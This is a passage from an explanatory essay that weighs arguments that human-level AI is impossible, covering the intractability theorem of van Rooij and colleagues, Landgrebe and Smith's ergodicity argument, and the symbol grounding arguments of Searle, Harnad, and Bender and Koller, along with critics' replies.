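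He shows the problem by replacing human behavior with image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, which neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. If "situation" means a photograph and "behavior" means its label, the proof works exactly as before, so it would show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. It would even show the same for the trivial task of learning whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

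A defender could correctly reply that ImageNet pictures have a fixed size, while intractability concerns what happens as problems grow. But the situations people face are also limited in size. NP-hardness does not establish the size at which a problem becomes infeasible, so using it to support a claim about the next few decades requires a further estimate, which van Rooij and colleagues do not derive from the theorem.

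Guerzhoy also rejects their claim to have found a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. They made Ingenia's task easier by giving her perfect data and a low standard for success, but harder by requiring her method to work on any distribution that can be sampled efficiently. We can't tell whether the real task is harder than hers without knowing which change has the larger effect.

Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only *efficiently sampled* distributions, which excludes sources too complex for any fast physical process to generate. This restriction fits the view that human thought is itself an efficient computation, but it still allows many distributions that are unlike human behavior. For example, a computer can generate pairs in which the "behavior" is one bit of the output of a cryptographic hash function, applied to the situation with a secret key. As far as anyone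 knows, no fast learner can predict that bit better than chance. People do not respond to situations in this way, and much of what they do follows strong patterns. Chess players usually follow the rules, so a model of human chess moves can rule out most sequences of moves from the start.

Protein folding suggests that a problem can be intractable in general but manageable for the cases found in nature. Finding the most stable shape of an arbitrary chain of amino acids is intractable in standard mathematical models, but AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* attributes this to evolution, which kept only proteins that fold reliably, so that they form a "tractable island inside an intractable ocean". The essay adds that reaching such an island may still require vast amounts of earlier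 work. Human behavior could be such an island too, but nobody has proved that it is.

### Two rules on sixty bits

How much a learner can infer from examples depends heavily on their source. Consider functions that take 60 bits and return one bit. There are 2^60 possible inputs, so there are 2^(2^60) such functions, and writing out the answers of one chosen at random takes about 144 petabytes. A trillion different examples cover less than a millionth of those answers and give no information about the rest, so even an ideal learner will be right only half the time on a new input.

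Now suppose the function is a parity rule. Someone secretly chooses some of the 60 positions, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. There are still 2^60 possible rules, far too many to try one by one, but each example gives a linear equation about which positions were chosen.

With three positions, for instance, let *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ each be 1 if the rule uses that position and 0 if it doesn't, and count 1 + 1 as 0. Suppose the input 110 gives 1, the input 011 gives 0 and the input 111 gives 0. Then *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1, *w*₂ + *w*₃ = 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ = 0. The first and third equations imply that *w*₃ is 1. The second then implies that *w*₂ is 1, and the first that *w*₁ is 0, so the rule uses the second and third positions.

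The same method works for 60 positions. Sixty independent equations determine the rule, and a computer can solve them almost instantly, in around 60³ = 216,000 simple steps. Random examples sometimes repeat information, so a learner needs about 62 of them on average. It then gets all 2^60 inputs right, though it has seen almost none of them.

The learner must know to look for a parity rule, though, a built-in preference that machine learning researchers call an inductive bias. Many training methods instead improve a guess gradually by measuring its accuracy. This is almost useless for parity, because two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess wrong about one position therefore scores no better than a guess wrong about thirty. *The subset parity learning problem* compares the task to buying a box that tells you whether you are getting "warmer" or "colder" but gives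 a random answer on all but about one in 10^30 presses. Simply solving the equations also stops working if a tenth of the answers are flipped at random, and nobody knows a fast method for long inputs in that case.

Parity is evidence against inferring that a particular rule is unlearnable just because most functions are. It is not a counterexample to the Ingenia theorem, which concerns methods that must learn *every* rule that a short program can compute. It also offers skeptics a better argument than the theorem does, which is that human intelligence might be learnable only with a bias that engineers have not found. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find such a bias, but he points out that this possibility is not a proof that nobody can.

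### Repairing the proof

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human behavior, followed by a reduction showing that learning *this* distribution is hard. Neither exists.

One possible shortcut for the proof is to find a part of human behavior that is as hard to learn as the worst case. People can follow instructions, so perhaps they can carry out any algorithm, including a hash function. Guerzhoy doubts that this would be enough. Human working memory is small, so a person would need pen and paper, and learning may become much easier if the training data includes the written steps or computer code for the same algorithm. A proof could exclude the steps and the code, but the result would then be less interesting. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret, truly random key, but this is no reason to think that a machine cannot learn to hold a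 conversation.

Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that engineers cannot avoid the problem by building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly build every piece and fit the pieces together, they would have a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out. This argument has the same gap as the theorem. Even if the theorem did apply to people, the argument would not rule out engineers building all the pieces and getting stuck only on combining them. To rule out a machine with human-level language, van Rooij and colleagues need the further claim that language is already so open-ended that the theorem applies to it directly.

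### The reply from evolution

Evolution, a physical process without a designer, produced human minds, which seems to show that producing them is feasible. Guerzhoy argues that the intractability argument would imply that either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event occurred. But as noted earlier, evolution solved a problem of only one size, and it had far more time and material than any company has.

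Van Rooij and colleagues never deny that human minds are possible, and they guarantee Ingenia that a suitable program exists. They can also answer that evolution solved a different problem. It kept organisms that survived and reproduced, rather than searching for a program to match a collection of human behavior.

They could also say that humanity was very lucky. Even if intelligent life arises on only one planet in a trillion trillion, anyone who asks how it arose must be on such a planet, so human existence is weak evidence that the process was easy. Coombs and Trestman (2025), in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, propose that vertebrates, cephalopods (such as octopuses) and arthropods (such as insects) independently evolved complex brains and cognition. If so, complex cognition does not require a one-off accident, which makes luck a less convincing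 explanation for intelligence in general. But human-level language evolved only once, as far as anyone knows, so luck may still explain that.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020), considers an agent that must choose a rational action in any situation it might face. This problem is NP-hard or worse in general, and they argue that intractability also arises at the level of evolution. This suggests that evolution cannot have found minds that always act rationally and must instead have produced minds that do well enough in the situations they meet. But if evolution produced human beings without solving the intractable problem, engineers may not need to solve it either.

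Children are a closer comparison than evolution. A child learns to behave like a human within about twenty years from a limited number of examples, so at least one kind of learner can learn human behavior from a feasible amount of data. A skeptic can reasonably reply that evolution gave the child's brain the right inductive bias. The dispute is then about whether engineers can find a good enough bias, which the Ingenia theorem does not address.

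### Inevitability and "decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues direct much of their argument against people who say that AGI is inevitable. They say that anyone who claims a search is bound to succeed in practice must have a tractable procedure that provably finds the target. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. However, someone who only thinks AGI is likely doesn't need such a procedure, since people often find things by methods that don't guarantee success.

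*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) presents a comparable argument about mathematics, that finding proofs is inherently hard for machines. One of its premises is that computability and complexity theory accurately measure this difficulty. By that measure the difficulty is extreme, since for most theories that mathematicians care about, no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. This remains true, but it was a poor guide to what AI would achieve. The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 required its model to find one proof, and the impossibility of deciding every statement is weak evidence of how hard that was.

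Van Rooij and colleagues extend their claim to existing AI systems. They call these systems "decoys", meaning that the systems seem human-like in casual tests but differ greatly from people in rigorous ones. They say that existing systems fail even the low standard in the theorem, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough".

The claim about the low standard is implausible for written language. Predicting the next token closely fits the AI-by-Learning problem, with the text so far as the situation and what a person wrote next as the behavior. If 100 of 100,000 possible tokens would be acceptable at some point in a text, random choice succeeds 0.1% of the time. A model that did no better would produce gibberish, and language models do not. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that writing is only a small part of human behavior, or that the failure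 appears only in more complex situations. The first reply depends on what "human-like" covers. The second is a prediction, but they do not say how complex the situations must be.

They also say that AI systems will always be wrong in exponentially many situations, but a system can make that many errors and still be very accurate. A program that makes one mistake in a million on 60-bit inputs is wrong on more than a trillion of them, and a user might never see an error. Their claim that careful testing exposes the decoys is easier to check, but the studies they cite are from 2023 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about the models of 2026.

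Van Rooij and Guest restated the argument in a 2026 article for psychologists. They write that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI, and that careful tests or even common-sense questions can unmask present systems. They cite the 2024 theorem as support but do not close the gap that Guerzhoy found. They also argue that an AI that predicts what people do may fail to explain how they think. Radboud University, where they work, illustrates this with tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before they understood the cause. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind, but it does not limit what the model can do.

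### Sorting the premises

| Premise | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought is a computation. | Assumption | Granted for the sake of argument |
| No fast randomized method solves NP-hard problems. | Assumption | Widely believed but unproved |
| Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. | Theorem | Proved by Hirahara |
| A fast method for AI-by-Learning on every efficiently sampled distribution would solve Perfect-vs-Chance. | Theorem | Proved by van Rooij and colleagues |
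| Human behavior is intractable to learn, like the worst of these distributions. | Linking premise | Unproved |
| An AI must reproduce the range of human behavior to count as human-level. | Definition | Disputed |

The definition matters because resembling people is different from matching their abilities. A chess program that beats every grandmaster often makes moves that no person would consider, so it is a poor model of human chess even though it plays better. A system could likewise outperform people at most economically valuable work, and so meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, while making different mistakes and responding to jokes in strange ways. Even a repaired theorem about imitating human behavior would not show that such a system is infeasible. The difference is sharper when training rewards correct answers, since this favors whatever passes the check, whether or not a person would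 have done it.

The linking premise can be tested, but a single high score won't refute it, because intractability concerns how fast the required data and computation grow as situations become more complex. Researchers would need to choose a kind of human behavior, such as answering questions about a story, and prepare versions of increasing complexity. They would then measure how much data and computation a model needs to stay a fixed margin above chance on new examples. If that amount grew with the square of the story's length, each doubling of the length would multiply it by four. If it doubled with every ten units of length, going from 100 to 200 units would multiply it by about a thousand, and going from 200 to 400 would multiply it by about a million. Polynomial growth up to the most complex situations people handle would be strong evidence against the premise. Sharply accelerating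 growth under every training method tested would support it, though a better method might still slow the growth, as linear algebra does for parity.

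## The argument that human intelligence cannot be modelled

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a suitable program exists and argue that nobody can feasibly find it. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded the German AI company Cognotekt, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, think the obstacle comes earlier. They made their case in a 2022 book, kept its core argument in the second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), and defended it again in an October 2026 paper. In outline, Landgrebe and Smith argue that:

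1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages do not show how any one history will go.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
4. Computers can only run mathematical models.
5. Therefore no computer will ever have general intelligence.

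Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as a clock, whose behavior explicit equations can describe. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features that make a system complex in their sense. Its parts and boundaries change over time. Different kinds of parts interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. The system is non-ergodic, and an energy source keeps it from settling into equilibrium. Its relation to its surroundings keeps changing, and small initial differences can grow into large ones.

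The book also describes complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that this makes them impossible to predict almost by definition. Under that definition, premise 3 is automatically true, but accepting premise 1 means assuming what the argument is supposed to prove. If complex systems are instead defined by the seven features, premise 1 is plausible, but premise 3 needs evidence.

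### Ergodicity and a coin toss

A quantity *X* is ergodic if its average over time in one history equals its average across all possible histories:

lim (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*] as *T* grows without limit.

Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealized bottle of water at rest. Over a long enough period, any one molecule spends half its time in the top half of the bottle, and at any moment half of all the molecules are there. Following one molecule for long enough therefore shows what the whole collection is like.

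The physicist Ole Peters devised a gamble that lacks this property. In *The infamous coin toss*, a player starts with $100 and tosses a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to the player's wealth and tails removes 40%. Across many players, the average after one round is (150 + 60)/2 = $105, a gain of 5%. But a player who tosses one head and one tail, in either order, ends up with $90, a loss of about 5% a round (√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949).

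The two averages soon diverge widely. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about $13,150, while a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few enormous wins pull up the average. The arithmetic is simple, but Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020) reports that economists reject the conclusions Peters draws for their field.

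The gamble is still easy to predict. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, use the logarithm of wealth, which rises by 0.405 after heads and falls by 0.511 after tails. These steps are ergodic, and their average is about −0.053. Over 1,000 rounds, only about one player in 7,000 comes out ahead, so a forecast that a given player will lose money is almost certain to be right. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, call a function of wealth whose changes are ergodic an "ergodicity transformation" and work out which kinds of process have one.

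Landgrebe and Smith reply that the example does not generalize to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. They may be right that no such transformation exists for a human life. But then people are hard to model because they lack recurrent patterns, and non-ergodicity alone does not show that they lack them. Human behavior also has many recurrent patterns, including grammar, working hours and the rules of chess.

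### From the coin toss to machine learning

A training program adjusts a model *f* to reduce its average error on *n* examples:

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is an input, *y*ᵢ is the correct output and ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is. Developers use this figure to estimate R(*f*), the average error on new cases. The estimate is reliable if the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. A difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift. For a spam filter, this happens when spammers change their wording.

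Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so some of the cases a model is used on will always fall outside its training distribution. In that case, low error in training and testing does not guarantee good performance in future.

However, non-ergodicity and distribution shift are different things. In Peters's gamble, the coin never changes. For another example, suppose someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, then tosses the chosen coin forever. The average across possible histories is 50% heads, but every history averages either 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. A learner who knows about the two coins can still predict it well. If nine of the first ten tosses are heads, the odds are about 43 million to one that it is the 90% coin. The learner only has to use the tosses so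 far, as a language model uses the text so far to predict the next token.

Real distribution shift is a more serious problem, and Landgrebe and Smith are right that it removes the guarantee. But a model may still work without a guarantee, just as a doctor trained on past patients may still treat the next one correctly. Researchers have to measure how much a model's performance drops under a given shift.

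### Does a machine need a model of the whole person?

Premises 3 and 4 appear to use "model" in two senses. In premise 3, a model is a description of a human being accurate enough to predict what the person will do. In premise 4, it is any function that a computer can run. A pocket calculator runs a function without describing a human being. To connect the premises, the book adds that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is "a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system".

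Rapaport rejects this addition and compares the argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He says one system *simulates* another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and *emulates* it if it also produces them in the same way. For example, two programs that sort lists into the same order by different methods simulate each other but don't emulate each other. AGI needs at most simulation. It doesn't need to match any particular person, because human abilities vary and a machine only has to perform within the human range.

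Simon makes a similar point about hurricanes. Forecasters may not be able to predict exactly where and when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, an AGI could have human-level intelligence without being a copy of anyone. The objection to copying is stronger against "uploading", the idea of preserving a particular person as software.

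Rapaport and Simon disagree about how accurate Landgrebe and Smith require a model to be. Rapaport thinks they demand perfection. They write that self-driving cars need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", and he replies that human drivers do not have it. Simon reads them more charitably, taking an "adequate" model to be one whose predictions are accurate enough for the task. This standard is sensible, but premise 3 must then be judged separately for each task, and engineers can do that only by trying to build such a model.

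In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast's partial emulation of the weather. The comparison helps their critics, since people rely on weather forecasts every day. Simon also mentions NASA's DART and OSIRIS-REx missions, which reached asteroids even though the equations for three or more bodies pulling on one another generally have no exact solution. These examples show that a system can be chaotic and still allow useful predictions, but they don't prove that an approximation of human intelligence would be good enough.

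### How people cope with novelty

Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. This raises the question of why a machine could not do the same.

Simon doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as the argument requires. Few people can foresee a stock market crash, and the best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. A machine can use flawed approximations too, and if coping requires accurate models, people do not cope either.

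Landgrebe and Smith could answer that people cope without using mathematical models. This would explain the difference between people and machines only if a machine, unlike a brain, needed such a model to respond well to its environment. Brains evolved without anyone writing equations for them, and developers trained language models without first writing down a model of English. They specified a network and a training method, and training found the weights. Landgrebe and Smith count the result as a huge "implicit" model and say that it will fail too, but scientists' inability to write equations for the brain is weak evidence about what training can find.

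They also hold that a machine is always a logic system and so can only partly emulate a complex one. Simon replies that simple rules can generate complex behavior. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbors are on, and elaborate moving structures emerge. He adds that training a neural network is itself non-ergodic, because different runs can get stuck in different solutions. It is unclear whether such systems have all seven features in the relevant sense, or whether intelligence requires all seven.

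### The argument that physics is computable

Many people reject the impossibility claim on the more general ground that the brain is a physical object and computers can simulate physics. The argument starts from the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealized computer, can do any calculation that a person could do by following mechanical rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. An ordinary Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems in his strict sense, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. If Deutsch's principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could in theory simulate it.

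One of Landgrebe and Smith's three answers is that Deutsch's principle is an unproved conjecture about physics. This is correct, so the argument from physics is not a proof, but their answer gives no particular reason to think that brains are an exception.

Their second answer is that to simulate a brain, someone would have to specify its Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression that determines how its state changes, along with the initial state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and the surroundings with which they exchange energy. Nobody can measure all that. This is a strong objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle, but Landgrebe and Smith say they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. They also accept that large neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions, but object that training may never find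 the right one. Their argument is therefore about whether anyone can obtain a suitable program, not whether a computer could run it.

Finally, they say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history and not predict an open environment. But a person does not need to predict the whole environment either. A simulated brain connected to cameras and microphones would receive new information as events happened, as a person does. If the simulation were exact and fast enough, it would respond as well as the original.

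### Two meanings of "cannot"

Rapaport's main objection is that the book moves between claiming that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems mathematically and claiming that no method for doing so could exist. Its argument depends on the second claim, but the evidence it offers is for the first.

The book cites the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof about intelligence in it. The halting problem shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write another program that requests the verdict on itself and then does the opposite, which would make the verdict wrong.

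University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) reports that Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. The law of conservation of energy rules out a machine that produces more energy than it takes in, but no accepted law rules out a machine as intelligent as a person. Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. Needing such a revolution would make AGI extremely difficult, but not impossible. Their book says that leading scientists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and notes that prehistoric hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus.

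The best-known attempt at a proof uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that for any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules that can do basic arithmetic, one can construct a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". Proving it would make the system contradict itself, so a consistent system cannot prove it, and the statement is therefore true. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a machine must be "a concrete instantiation of a formal system" (quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, 2025). For every consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there would then be a statement of this kind that the machine could not prove but a person could see was true. Lucas concluded that minds are not machines, and Roger Penrose later developed the argument.

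The standard reply is that a person can see that a system's Gödel sentence is true only by knowing that the system is consistent. For a program complicated enough to match a human mathematician, perhaps nobody could know this. People can prove that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, but a system with enough arithmetic can prove that too. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) describes a different reply by Alan Turing, that the objection assumes a machine that never makes errors, which intelligence does not require. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) shows where a simple version of Penrose's argument fails and defends a repaired one. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, observes that no proof that some part of cognition is uncomputable is as generally accepted as the proof that the halting problem is.

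### The prediction that can be tested

Landgrebe and Smith spend much of their 2026 paper on faults in benchmarks but concede that these faults do not prove their thesis. They call the thesis "modal and universal", meaning that it covers every possible machine, whereas a fault in a benchmark affects only that test. They also grant that models make measurable but smaller gains on tests that resist contamination. No finite run of successes can refute a claim that machines will never have general intelligence. If a model passes a test, Landgrebe and Smith can say that the task was not open-ended enough.

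Landgrebe and Smith have also made claims that evidence can count against. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they wrote that the machine learning methods used for translation "cannot be extended to cope with human dialogue". They argued that dialogue fits no known type of mathematical model, that it varies too much for anyone to collect enough training data, and that much of its meaning is never put into words. For them, a machine has AGI only if it can discuss an open-ended variety of topics without the person having to make a special effort. In 2023 Rapaport wrote that ChatGPT arguably responds appropriately in any given conversation, though he denied that it understands what it writes. Their prediction therefore looks wrong for ordinary written conversation. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that no machine has mastered dialogue "in its full generality", but that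 claim is much harder to test.

Their 2026 prediction is that models will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is already false. Suppose only ten tokens could plausibly come next at each point in a text. There would then be 10^20 plausible passages of 20 tokens, and a training set of 20 trillion tokens could contain at most one in five million of them. Most new passages of that length are therefore absent from the training data, and language models routinely handle them.

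The prediction is more interesting if "absent" means that the *kind* of problem is new, not just the wording. Astra's success at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against this version, though only for tasks with fixed rules. Landgrebe and Smith call for tests that are hard for developers to optimize for and that use non-ergodic data, kept out of training and continuously renewed. They expect models to fail such tests, but they do not say how large a failure would confirm the prediction or what result would refute it.

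A fair test would settle both points in advance and give the same tasks to people who had not prepared for them. After a model's training ended, researchers could write tasks in an invented language, or simulate a business whose customers and suppliers change their behavior partway through. They would vary how much the tasks differ from familiar ones and replace every task after each round. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, the models' scores should drop sharply as the tasks become less familiar, while people's scores drop much less. If models did as well as people over many rounds, the prediction would be false. If every model did far worse, that would be good evidence against current methods, but a later method might still succeed.

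## The argument from symbol grounding

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that anyone can build a machine that behaves intelligently. Someone who accepts the symbol grounding argument can grant that such a machine will be built and still deny that it knows what its words mean. A symbol is grounded when the system using it, rather than an outside interpreter, connects it to what it refers to. The word "coconut" in a printed book refers to coconuts only because readers make the connection. Many skeptics think the same is true of a language model's words.

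The philosopher John Searle published one version of the argument in 1980, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad published another in 1990. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, aimed theirs at language models. The versions differ on whether a machine without grounding could pass for a person in conversation. Searle assumes it could, while Bender and Koller predict that careful questioning would expose it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the versions as a single line of thought despite this difference.

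### Searle's room

Searle imagined doing a computer's work by hand. He sits in a closed room, and slips of paper covered in Chinese characters, which he cannot read, come through a slot. He uses a rulebook to choose which characters to copy onto a new slip, based only on their shapes, and pushes the slip back out. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with someone fluent in Chinese. Searle says he would still not understand a word of the exchange. A computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that running a program is never enough to produce understanding.

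The usual objection is that Searle is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rulebook and paper. Searle replied that he could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. His critics can answer that a person carrying out billions of memorized rules may be running a process whose results he can't access, much as people are unaware of most of what their own visual system does. The thought experiment is consistent with both descriptions.

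In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) compares the machine with a brain. At the lowest level, a brain is only neurons firing, yet almost everyone agrees that this firing produces meaning. So describing a machine's small steps cannot by itself show that meaning is absent. Searle agreed that brains produce understanding, but he attributed this to their biology, not to any program they run.

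### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition consists of more characters, which the learner must look up in turn, so the learner never connects any character to the thing it refers to. Scholars have deciphered dead languages from texts alone, but as Harnad noted, they already spoke a language and had experience of the world.

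Harnad also proposed a solution. A system could learn to recognize horses by seeing many of them, learn stripes in the same way, and attach a word to each. It could then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognize the first zebra it meets. Harnad thought neural networks were well suited to learning these basic categories, and a system may not need many of them. In 2016 he and several colleagues treated dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. They found that the smallest set of words that could define all the others was about 1% of the dictionary. A system that had learned perhaps a thousand well-chosen words from experience could in principle learn the rest from text.

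Harnad applied this argument to language models in *Language Writ Large*, a 2024 essay in the form of a dialogue with GPT-4. He denies that ChatGPT understands anything, because nothing connects its words directly to what they refer to. But he admits that its abilities are surprising and that nobody can explain them. He tentatively suggests that it has these abilities because the people who wrote its training text had grounded their words, and because text on this scale keeps some of the structure of what it describes. If a system can do so much with words that only people have grounded, its lack of grounding is a poor guide to which tasks it will fail.

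### The octopus and a definition of meaning

In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

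The octopus handles small talk well, since such messages mostly serve a social purpose. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for improvements. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies with something B often said, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail at this point.

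They conclude that no system trained on form alone can learn meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Let *E* be the set of expressions in a language and *I* the set of communicative intents, which are the things speakers want to convey or bring about. Meaning is then a relation:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Meaning, in this argument, is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which people can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*. One pair might link "Open the window!" to the speaker's wish that the listener open a particular window. Understanding *e* means recovering *i* from it. A second relation, *C*, links expressions to their conventional meanings, which stay the same across uses. *C* must also connect expressions to something outside language, for example by giving people a way to check a sentence against a model of the world.

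A pure text collection contains only members of *E*. It contains no pairs (*e*, *i*), so a learner that sees only text never observes *M*, however much text it sees. This follows from the definition alone, but the definition doesn't settle whether the learner can *infer* *M*. Bender and Koller say that text carries too little signal for that inference. This linking premise of their argument is a claim about learnability, so it could turn out to be false.

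Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares the octopus to early astronomers, who tried to predict the motions of the planets without knowing why they moved. The astronomers went through several wrong theories, and preferring simpler theories can help in choosing between them. The octopus could likewise look for the simplest world that would explain the messages. It might notice that certain words come up when the tide is high, and work from those toward conversations about physics. If sensing the tide isn't allowed, it might start from a number such as π instead. Guerzhoy grants that being unable to experiment can affect how fast the octopus learns, but sees no clear reason why the task is impossible in principle.

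Text does leave some things open. A reader with no body and no pictures could learn that most people write with the right hand and that the heart lies slightly to the left. These sentences would be just as true in a mirror-image world, so the reader could not work out which side is which, no matter how many of them they read. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) proves a more general limit, that a system trained on forms without their context learns an impoverished representation of what speakers intend, however much text it sees. One reason may be that the same words can express different intents. "It's cold in here", for example, can be a complaint or a request to shut the window. This limit is weaker than Bender and Koller's claim that recovering intents from form alone is "hopeless", because an impoverished representation can still be useful.

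### What GPT-2 and later models did with the prompts

In December 2019 Bender and Koller tried GPT-2 in place of the octopus. In their prompt, a man called Robinson cries out that a bear is chasing him and he has only some sticks, and a survivalist begins to answer. They printed the first five completions without selecting among them. In one, the survivalist tells Robinson to punch the bear and run to the store. In another he is told to place the sticks over his head, and in a third to strap them to his chest and run away. For "Three plus five equals", the sum mentioned earlier, four of GPT-2's completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and one gave no number.

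When the paper appeared in July 2020, GPT-3's results had already refuted its prediction about arithmetic. Getting three plus five right proves little, since the answer is in many texts, but GPT-3 also scored 100% on two-digit addition and about 80% on three-digit addition when given a few examples in the prompt. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 was not simply looking up the answers. But it had not learned a fully general method, since it got only about 9% of five-digit additions right.

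The bear question is harder to score because Bender and Koller set no rule for what counts as a helpful answer. The right advice also depends on the species, since a person should generally fight back against an attacking black bear but play dead when a grizzly attacks. By 2024, language models gave the right advice when the question named the species. But Bender and Koller's claim covers only systems trained purely to predict strings, and developers had also trained most of these models with human feedback and some on images, so they are a less clean test than GPT-3.

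The octopus heard only two people chatting, whereas a language model has read survival guides. The story therefore gives the octopus two handicaps at once, since it has no contact with the islands and has also read very little. A person who had only ever heard island gossip might have no advice about bears either. Bender and Koller cannot attribute the failure to too little text, because they say that the amount of text is irrelevant. They argue that people constantly find new things to say, so the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This argument overlooks learners that find a rule, such as the parity learner described earlier.

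Bender and Koller took GPT-2's bad advice as a sign that it did not know what the words meant. If so, good advice should be at least some evidence that a model does know. Their remarks on translation suggest that they might not accept this. Some programs learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if these became as accurate as programs trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they add that accurate translation might not require understanding. If the same reply can be given to every success, no success could refute their conclusion.

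### Stochastic parrots

The best-known slogan for this view is "stochastic parrot", which Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues defined as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on probabilities and without reference to meaning. This definition makes one claim about how the system works and another about meaning. GPT-3's three-digit sums count against the claim about how it works, because a system that only stitched together remembered sequences would rarely get a sum right unless it remembered that sum. The claim about meaning has the same problems as Bender and Koller's.

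*Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) quotes a newer version of the argument by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who write that models "only manipulate the form of language". The essay replies that a general-purpose network with a simple learning rule has learned to use language. It adds that, before further training, models can produce implausible sentences, such as one about a cat barking at a dog, but struggle to produce ungrammatical or truly meaningless ones.

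*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that the models it tested failed to learn a generalization based purely on form that people made readily. This is a real weakness in those models, but not the one you would expect from the parrot slogan, since a parrot should at least be good at form.

### Meaning without direct contact

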